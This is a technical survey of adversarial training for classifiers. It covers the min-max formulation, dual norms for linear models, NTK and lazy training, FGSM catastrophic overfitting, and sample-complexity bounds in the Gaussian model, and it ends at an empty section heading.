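# Adversarial training in linear classifiers, and why its theory has not transferred to practical deep networks

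## Adversarial training and three meanings of linear

Adversarial training is a method of fitting a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do not alter its answers. Each training step replaces every example with the most damaging version an attacker could produce within a fixed limit, then adjusts the model to answer correctly on that version. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), it remains the most effective empirical defence against such attacks. It is empirical because experiments support it, but no proof rules out a stronger attack.

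Theorists can analyse adversarial training almost completely for linear classifiers, which base their answers on a weighted sum of their inputs. Deep neural networks stack many layers of such sums with nonlinear functions between them, so most of the analysis does not apply to them without changes. How much the linear theory can explain about deep networks depends partly on which of the literature's three meanings of "linear" is used.

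### Attacks, budgets and the min-max problem

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. With two classes, the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model computes a single number $f(x)$, its score, and predicts the label that matches the score's sign. The score also depends on the parameters $\theta$, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, averaged over the training examples. The loss is large when the score has the wrong sign. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

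An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, also require that the model classify the original input correctly.

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. Much of the work on images uses the max norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker can shift every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ at once. The Euclidean norm instead measures the overall length of the change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

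Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivated the max norm by the precision of sensors. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. But they also attacked handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, reasoning that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people can still read the result. Researchers set the budget to suit the data, as a substitute for human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

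Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under any attack within the budget. True robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, since the attacker can leave the input unchanged. In practice, researchers measure accuracy under a particular attack, which gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy because a stronger attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack and budget are specified.

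Mądry and colleagues cast adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. For a training set of $n$ examples it takes the following form, which Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, also use:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that most raises the loss on each example. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these worst losses. Problems of this form have a long history in statistics and robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace to Abraham Wald. The formulation is appealing because a small enough worst loss at an input guarantees that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction there.

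The guarantee holds only if the inner problem is solved. In a deep network, the loss has many separate peaks inside the budget, and no practical method is certain to find the highest one when the network is large, so practitioners search with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, according to the gradient at the original input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. Adversarial training with PGD alternates between attacking the current model and updating its parameters on the attacked examples as though they were ordinary data. The procedure is hard to analyse in large part because each attack depends on the current model, which depends on all the earlier attacks.

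### Linear in the input, in the features, in the parameters

The simplest linear model scores an input $x$ as $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by $w\cdot\delta$ for every input. The same perturbation is therefore the worst for all inputs with the same label, and a short formula gives it, so the inner maximisation needs no search.

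A model can also be linear in fixed features of the input, with the score $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. The features are the entries of $\phi(x)$, which the model computes from the input before taking the weighted sum. They are fixed if training changes $w$ but not $\phi$. Suppose the input is a single number, the only feature is $x^2$, and its weight is 1. Adding 0.1 to the input raises the score by 0.21 when $x=1$ and by 0.61 when $x=3$. The score is still linear in $w$, but the effect of a given perturbation on the score now depends on the input.

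Fixed features thus simplify the outer minimisation in the min-max problem. For any given perturbation, the usual losses are convex in $w$, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex, so every local minimum of the outer problem is global. The attacker, however, can change $\phi(x)$ only by changing $x$, so an irregular $\phi$ can make the inner maximisation irregular too.

The remaining meaning applies to neural networks, whose scores are generally curved in both the input and the parameters. Training starts from random initial weights $\theta_0$. As long as the parameters stay near that point, calculus gives a first-order expansion of the score:

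$$f(\theta,x)\;\approx\; f(\theta_0,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is the linearised network. The gradient in it has one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the score at $x$ changes with that parameter. These entries depend on $x$ and the initial weights, and they do not change during training. A linearised network is therefore a linear model on fixed features, and the architecture and random initial weights determine those features.

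It can still be curved in its input. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write out the case of a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units, $f(x)=\alpha\sum_i a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. If training changes each $a_i$ by $b_i$ and each $w_i$ by $c_i$, the linearised network adds to the initial score the amount

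$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,(c_i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x),$$

in which $a_i$ and $w_i$ keep their initial values. Every $b_i$ and $c_i$ appears only to the first power, so the expression is linear in what training changes. The input sits inside $\sigma$ and its derivative $\sigma'$. With the common choice $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, the derivative acts as a switch, on where $w_i\cdot x$ is positive and off where it is negative. Linearised training can change how much each unit contributes on its active side, but every boundary between on and off stays where the random initial weights put it.

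*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) draws the same distinction, describing sufficiently wide networks as linear in the updates to their parameters "but not usually their inputs". It gives deep linear networks, which stack layers with no nonlinear function between them, as the reverse case. With two parameters $p$ and $q$, such a network might compute $p\,q\,x$, which is linear in $x$ but not jointly linear in $p$ and $q$.

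The distinction matters in adversarial training because the defender changes the parameters and the attacker changes the input. When Fu and Wang extended the theory of linearised networks to adversarial training, they found the linearised network's slope with respect to the input intractable and used the initial network's slope instead. They reasoned that a wide network, being nearly linear in its parameters, should also be nearly linear under slight perturbations of the input. Near-linearity in the input does not follow from the first-order expansion above, so it is an additional assumption, and it is more plausible for small perturbation budgets than for large ones.

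### The neural tangent kernel and the lazy regime

Whether a network's features stay fixed is something one can measure. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the quantity that does so. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of a network's parameter gradients at two inputs:

$$K_\theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x').$$

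Suppose gradient descent takes one small step of size $\eta$ on a single example $x'$. The parameters move by $-\eta\,g\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x')$, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score at $x'$. To first order, the score at another input $x$ then moves by $-\eta\,g\,K_\theta(x,x')$. The kernel value therefore measures how strongly training on $x'$ affects the score at $x$, with zero meaning no effect.

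In an ordinary network, the kernel is random at the start because the initial weights are random, and it changes as training changes the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) showed in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the kernel is constant exactly when the score is linear in the parameters, meaning that it has the form $\theta\cdot\phi(x)+f_0(x)$ for some feature map $\phi$ and some function $f_0$ that does not depend on the parameters. When the kernel is constant, ordinary training under the squared loss has an explicit solution at every moment, which accounts for much of the theory's appeal.

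Any network follows its linearisation for the first few training steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) introduced the name "lazy training" for the less expected case in which the network does so until training stops. The loss then falls substantially while the gradient features hardly change. Making the network very wide is one way to produce lazy training. Chizat and colleagues emphasise another method, setting the initial score to zero and multiplying the score by a large constant, which works for almost any model with adjustable parameters. Tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the labels, and the model's curvature is negligible over such short distances.

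In the lazy regime, the weights move too little for the curvature of the score as a function of the weights to matter. Liu and colleagues show that wide networks can meet this condition because the curvature vanishes as the network widens. They correct the common summary that the weights barely move. With one hidden layer of $m$ units, each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt{m}$, but about $m$ weights move, so the total Euclidean distance is about $\sqrt{m\cdot 1/m}=1$ at any width. Width alone does not make the curvature vanish. A nonlinear function applied to the output keeps the kernel changing however wide the hidden layers are, and a single narrow layer in the middle generally has the same effect.

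A researcher can also train a network normally for a while, then linearise it around the weights it has reached rather than its initial weights. The features are fixed from then on, but training has already shaped them. The NTK at the random initial weights is called the initial kernel, and the NTK after some training is called a learned kernel.

### The claim under test

In 2022, Loo, Hasani and colleagues described a common complaint about the linear theory in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. They wrote that adversarial training is far easier to analyse in linear classification, where several papers have studied it, but that these analyses "have not been very practically useful" because a network must depart a long way from linear behaviour to reach high standard accuracy. Lee and Chung still noted in 2026 that theoretical studies of robustness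 have largely concentrated on simplified linear models or the lazy regime. The 2022 argument has three premises.

1. Fixed features make adversarial training tractable.
2. To reach high standard accuracy, a network has to leave the regime of fixed features.
3. Analyses that assume fixed features have therefore been of little practical use.

The third premise does not follow from the other two, despite its "therefore". A theory can rest on a false assumption and still predict correctly, so the third premise needs its own evidence.

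Loo and colleagues also qualify the claim in the same passage. They argue, based on their experiments, that a linearised network can reach high standard and robust accuracy if it uses the learned kernel instead of the initial one. They propose this setting as a middle ground that performs well and still allows many tools of the linear analysis. They therefore object mainly to features that come from random initial weights, and less to linear analysis itself.

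The premise about tractability is problematic because the three works behind it study models that are linear in different senses. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied linear classifiers on simple synthetic data, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied networks close to their initial weights, and Bartlett and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random weights. It is unclear how much of the tractability comes from fixed features and how much from linearity in the input, which fixed features do not provide.

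To support the premise about accuracy, Loo and colleagues cite *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020), which compared the standard accuracy of ordinary networks and fixed-kernel methods on image classification. Which of the two was more accurate depended on the architecture, so the premise is too strong as a general rule. This leaves open which networks must change their features to be accurate, and whether robust accuracy requires more change than standard accuracy does.

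Whether the linear theory is useful in practice depends on what counts as useful. A theory may be far off about a real network's robust accuracy and still correctly predict whether more data, a larger perturbation budget or longer training will raise or lower it. Which of the linear theory's predictions still hold once features change? If linear analysis works well only on learned features, can it explain how adversarial training learns them?

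## Finding the worst perturbation

For a linear classifier, substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the min-max problem leaves a convex minimisation. FGSM, the one-step attack, applies the same formula to a deep network as if the network were linear near each input. That approximation is often good enough to attack a network. Training on the resulting perturbed inputs is riskier, because it can change the network until the approximation no longer holds.

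### The dual norm

The margin of a linear classifier, $y(w\cdot x+b)$, is positive when the classifier is right. Common losses, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ of a margin $m$, fall as the margin grows, so the attacker does best by making the margin as small as possible. A perturbation $\delta$ adds $y(w\cdot\delta)$ to the margin, and the most negative amount it can add is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,(w\cdot\delta)\;=\;-\epsilon\max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u\;=\;-\epsilon\,\|w\|_*.$$

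In the first step, we write $\delta$ as $-y\epsilon u$. In the second, we define the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ as the largest change in the score per unit of budget.

Under a per-coordinate budget, coordinate $j$ can change the score by at most $\epsilon|w_j|$, and the attacker can reach that limit in every coordinate at once. The dual norm is therefore the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst perturbation is $-y\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Under a Euclidean budget, the worst perturbation is parallel to $w$, so the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $w$. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the formula for the norms in between. For a budget in the $p$-norm, with $q$ defined by $1/p+1/q=1$, the size of the worst change to coordinate $j$ is proportional to $|w_j|^{q-1}$. At $q=2$ (Euclidean) this is proportional to $|w_j|$,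 and at $q=1$ (per-coordinate) every coordinate changes by the same amount.

Suppose $w=(3,-4)$, $b=0$, $x=(2,1)$ and $y=+1$, so the margin is $6-4=2$. The absolute weights sum to 7, so an attacker with a per-coordinate budget of 0.2 can reduce the margin by at most $0.2\times7=1.4$, to 0.6, by moving the input to $(1.8,\,1.2)$. With a per-coordinate budget of 0.3, the attacker can reduce the margin by 2.1, to $-0.1$, which flips the predicted label. The Euclidean length of $w$ is 5, so an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most 1.5, to 0.5. The smallest budget that can bring the margin to zero is $2/7\approx0.29$ per coordinate, or $2/5=0.4$ in Euclidean length.

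With the worst case in closed form, the inner maximisation disappears from the training problem:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

The expression inside $\ell$ is a linear function of the parameters minus a norm, so it is concave. A convex, decreasing loss of a concave expression is convex, and so is the average over the examples.

The same simplification works for regression losses such as the squared error, even though they do not decrease everywhere. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, notes that an attacker with a Euclidean budget can shift the score by any amount between $-\epsilon\|w\|$ and $+\epsilon\|w\|$. A convex loss is greatest at one end of that interval, so the attacker only has to compare the two ends. Sabelli also uses Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of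 the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient with the worst perturbation held fixed, provided that perturbation is unique. This justifies alternating attacks with ordinary weight updates. The alternation can still fail to converge, because the worst perturbation jumps when a weight changes sign.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same calculation to explain why adversarial examples exist. If $w$ has $n$ entries of average magnitude $m$, an attacker with a per-coordinate budget of $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon mn$. This shift grows in proportion to $n$ even when the per-coordinate budget stays fixed. Random noise shifts the score much less because its effects mostly cancel. If the weights have equal magnitude, changing each coordinate by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random typically shifts the score by about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For a handwritten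 digit of 784 pixels, the attacker's shift is 28 times as large.

FGSM with a per-pixel budget of 0.25 raised a logistic regression's error rate on 3s versus 7s from 1.6% to 99%. No other perturbation within the budget could have raised it further, because FGSM finds the worst one exactly for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues then argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers choose nearly linear components to make training easy. At the same budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training the same kind of network on random noise of the same size only lowered the error rate to 86.2%, while training a larger network on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%.

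On examples built to fool the deep network, a linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network in 84.6% of the cases where both erred. For a strongly nonlinear model, the figure was only 54.3%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning their input space divides into regions with a single linear function in each. The study found many such regions along the path from an image to its FGSM version, and more than along random directions. This rules out the network being a single linear function throughout the budget, but it could still be approximately linear, because neighbouring regions can have nearly equal slopes. FGSM depends on how far the gradient turns within the budget, which a count of regions does not measure.

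### A penalty inside the loss

The term $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ resembles weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of the size of the weights to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the margin, before the loss function applies. For the logistic loss, the rate at which one example's loss grows with $\|w\|_*$ is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1+e^{m'}},$$

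where $m'$ is the margin left after the attack. In the worked example with a per-coordinate budget of 0.2, $m'$ is 0.6 and the rate is about 0.07. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises $m'$ to 6 and cuts the rate to about 0.0005. The penalty almost vanishes, whereas weight decay would press on the larger weights as hard as before. With a budget of 0.3 the attack succeeds, and the same scaling takes $m'$ from $-0.1$ to $-1$ and raises the rate from about 0.16 to 0.22. Adversarial training therefore stops penalising large weights on examples that the classifier can defend, and penalises them harder on examples that it cannot.

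Weight decay also overstates what an attacker can do when there are several classes, because one perturbation can rarely work against every class's weights at once. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference when they trained deep networks on handwritten digits. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 gave good results. Weight decay on the sum of absolute weights in the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit.

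### What remains without linearity in the input

The closed form for the worst perturbation depends on the model being linear in its input. A model that is linear only in its parameters generally has no such closed form, but its adversarial training problem is still convex if the loss is convex. A deep network generally has neither property.

| Model | Finding the worst perturbation | Fitting the parameters |
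|---|---|---|
| Linear in the input | Exact formula | Convex |
| Linear in the parameters, on fixed features that are curved in the input | Generally hard, with possible local peaks | Convex if the attacker finds the exact worst case |
| Deep network with learned features | Hard, and no formula | Not convex |

The condition in the middle row matters because the convexity comes from taking an exact maximum. If the attacker finds a good perturbation but not the worst one, the training loss is below the true maximum. The chosen perturbation also changes with the weights, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex. Convergence proofs that assume an exact attacker avoid this problem.

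For deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that computing the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The usual classification loss is still convex in the network's output scores, even though the scores are not convex in the input. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, used this convexity to bound the loss on a perturbed input by a quadratic function of how far the scores move. Training on the bound improved the robustness of existing methods, but it still requires a standard attack to generate the perturbations.

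### Training deep networks on the linear answer

FGSM replaces $w$ in the closed form with the gradient of the loss at the input. For a linear classifier, the gradients at inputs with the same label differ in length but not in direction, so one step finds the worst perturbation exactly. For a deep network, one step is guaranteed to be optimal only if the gradient stays constant across all allowed perturbations. FGSM is attractive because it takes little computation, only one gradient per attack.

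Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tested how well this low-compute training works. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a per-coordinate budget of 8/255, and evaluated with PGD using 50 steps and 10 random restarts. They modified FGSM to start from a random point inside the budget instead of the original image.

| Attack used in training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, budget 8/255 |
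|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In both failures, robust accuracy under PGD rose at first and then suddenly dropped to zero, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Stopping plain FGSM training before the collapse preserved a PGD accuracy of 38.86%, but standard accuracy was only 71.14%. They suggested that the random start helps because the model trains on perturbations from throughout the budget, not only those that use the full budget in every coordinate.

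Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by training with PGD but pushing every perturbation out to a full $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in each coordinate. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training did not need perturbations from the interior of the allowed set. They argued instead that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Their next experiment supports this. With early stopping, FGSM with a smaller step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step. The random start only postponed the problem to larger budgets, and robust accuracy was back at 0% by 10/255.

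The collapse coincides with a drop in gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Gradient alignment is 1 when the loss is locally linear and near 0 when the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. In FGSM training at 8/255, the collapse came at around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss had become curved in a way that made the one-step attack harmless but left many damaging perturbations elsewhere in the budget.

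The collapse does not require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a convolutional network with one layer and four filters, which are small patterns of weights that the network applies across the whole image. One filter had become an edge detector, a type known to amplify fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

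They also proved that, in such a network with random initial weights and very many filters and image patches, gradient alignment is at least 0.5, and close to 1 for the small budgets in common use. FGSM training therefore starts with a nearly exact attack. The proof covers only random weights, and the filter that destroyed the linearity was learned during training, so the linear prediction holds at initialisation but fails because the features change.

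Adding a penalty for low gradient alignment prevented the collapse, even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. This suggests that the loss of linearity is a cause of the collapse and not just a symptom. However, the penalty tripled the training time, which removed much of FGSM's speed advantage.

### Catastrophic overfitting since 2025

Plain FGSM training still collapses. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Mehouachi and Jabari report a PGD accuracy of 25.86% after FGSM training at a budget of 4/255, but only 0.08% at 6/255. They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates. FGSM spends the full budget on every coordinate, including those with almost no gradient. This is harmless in a linear model, because moving a coordinate with a tiny weight by the full budget has little effect on the output. In a curved network,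 the same moves can take the input to a point where the original gradient no longer predicts how the loss changes. Choosing the exponent $p$ separately for each image, lower where the gradient is more concentrated, raised PGD accuracy at 6/255 to 19.79%.

Part of their evidence is that CIFAR-10 training collapsed under a per-coordinate budget of 8/255 but not under a Euclidean budget of 32/255. This comparison changes both the size and the shape of the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so moving each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, about 14 times the Euclidean budget. Lowering $p$ at a fixed $\epsilon$ also shortens the longest permitted perturbation. The results are therefore equally consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's simpler account, in which the perturbation's length is what matters.

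*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient that produces the attack with the gradient at the attacked input, which training computes anyway. In one run, the resulting measure began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD. After a collapse, the network resisted one-step attacks at some step sizes but failed at others, including much smaller ones, because it had fitted the particular distance at which the training attack landed.

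Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asked why training does not correct the error. Within 100 batches, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while standard accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Robustness fell by 69–77% along this path, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, so nothing in the loss pushed the weights back. In a linear classifier, such drift would show in the training loss, because the training attack finds the exact worst case.

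Other explanations start from what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. In this account, FGSM perturbations carry a weak pattern specific to the true class, and the network learns to predict the label from it. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Adding a loss term based on each class's average perturbation kept final accuracy at 33.99% under ten-step PGD. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features that several classes share. Both accounts are compatible with a loss of local linearity. They describe which features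 replace the robust ones, while gradient alignment measures the effect on the attack.

Catastrophic overfitting is now largely avoidable on standard benchmarks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty methods under identical conditions and tested them with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy, against 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, in well under half the time. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they can miss a later collapse. Even plain FGSM scored 37.28% on this measure. Stability also varies widely among methods. One that explicitly encourages local linearity had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over three runs, so penalizing curvature does not guarantee a reliable result.

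Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. On CIFAR-10, half the runs of the underlying method collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

Success on CIFAR-10 may not predict success on harder data. Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step size during training according to the measured curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10 their method nearly always chose the largest step available, which suggests that the loss stayed close to linear. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it had to keep adjusting the step. It reached 35.54% accuracy there under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, compared with 0.42% for plain FGSM and 1.90% for a well-known method that adds stronger random noise.

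## How many examples robust learning needs

Training against a strong attack can make a classifier much more robust on its training examples than on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD until it resisted attack on nearly all of its training images. On test images, its accuracy under PGD was 47%, about 50 percentage points lower. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure was specific to robustness. They suspected that the training set was too small, so they studied synthetic data simple enough that they could calculate how many examples a learner needs.

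### Standard and robust error in the Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $y\mu$ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates, so the two classes form round clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The vector $\mu$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon=0.25$ can therefore cancel about a quarter of the signal in a typical coordinate.

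For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the margin on a random input is normally distributed with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$. The attacker lowers every margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write the two error rates as

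$$\text{standard error}=Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust error}=Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

A simple way to learn $w$ is to multiply each training input by its label and take the average, $w=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$. Each weight then equals the matching coordinate of $\mu$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

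Suppose $d=10{,}000$, every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1, $\sigma=6.5$ and $\epsilon=0.25$. After a single training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 6.5. On ordinary inputs, the noise in the weights mostly cancels across the 10,000 coordinates, so the average margin is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 4,300, and the classifier errs on only 1% of new inputs. But an attacker can reduce every margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, where the noise does not cancel. That sum is about 52,500, so the attack subtracts about 13,100 from every margin. The average margin falls to about $-3{,}100$, and the classifier errs on 77% of inputs.

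More examples shrink the noise. The formulas give these typical values:

| Training examples | Standard error | Robust error (exact worst case, per-coordinate budget 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 42% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 7% |
| 6 | below 0.001% | 0.9% |

A learner that knew $\mu$ exactly would make almost no errors of either kind, since the attacker could subtract only 2,500 from an average margin of 10,000. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the only obstacle to learning it is the shortage of examples.

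Robust learning needs more examples as the dimension grows. With one example, the ratio inside $Q$ for standard error is roughly $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$, so $\sigma$ must grow like $d^{1/4}$ to keep the standard accuracy from one example the same in every dimension. The attack stops succeeding on most inputs once the noise in each weight, $\sigma/\sqrt n$, falls to about $1/\epsilon$. That happens when $n$ is about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which grows like $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$, then $64\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for a robust error of 1% with high probability, for budgets $\epsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. For smaller budgets, one example is enough.

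### A lower bound for every learning algorithm

Schmidt and colleagues proved that in this model no method, including a deep network, can do much better than averaging the same examples. Their proof assumes that $\mu$ is unknown and that each of its coordinates is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\mu$ is $\hat\mu$, the average of the signed examples multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$ to shrink it towards zero. Given only the training data, a new positive example follows a normal distribution centred at $\hat\mu$, and a new negative example follows the same distribution centred at $-\hat\mu$. If no coordinate of $\hat\mu$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\hat\mu$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both distributions are then centred at zero, so no classifier can do better than chance.

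It remains to check when $\hat\mu$ fits inside the budget. Each of its coordinates is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, and the largest of $d$ such values is typically about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that. With some room to spare, the attack fits whenever

$$n\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d},$$

and the expected robust error is then at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. With $\sigma$ growing like $d^{1/4}$, the right-hand side grows like $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, which matches the upper bound apart from the logarithm.

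The attacker in this proof uses one perturbation per class, computed from the training data without looking at the classifier. The same perturbation therefore works against every learner, whatever its architecture or computing power, so a deep network can beat the bound only if real data differ from the model. Schmidt and colleagues list two ways this could happen. Real images may contain less noise relative to their signal, or the learner may have prior information about the direction $\mu$. The bound is an average over all the directions $\mu$ could take, so an algorithm could do well on the few that occur in natural images and badly on all others without contradicting it. Convolutional layers already build in some of this prior information.

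The bound also describes only how the required number of examples grows with $d$, not how large an actual data set must be. With $\epsilon=0.25$ and $\sigma=0.65\,d^{1/4}$, as in the worked example, the formula exceeds one example only when $d$ is above roughly 27 million, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates.

### Thresholding and the Bernoulli model

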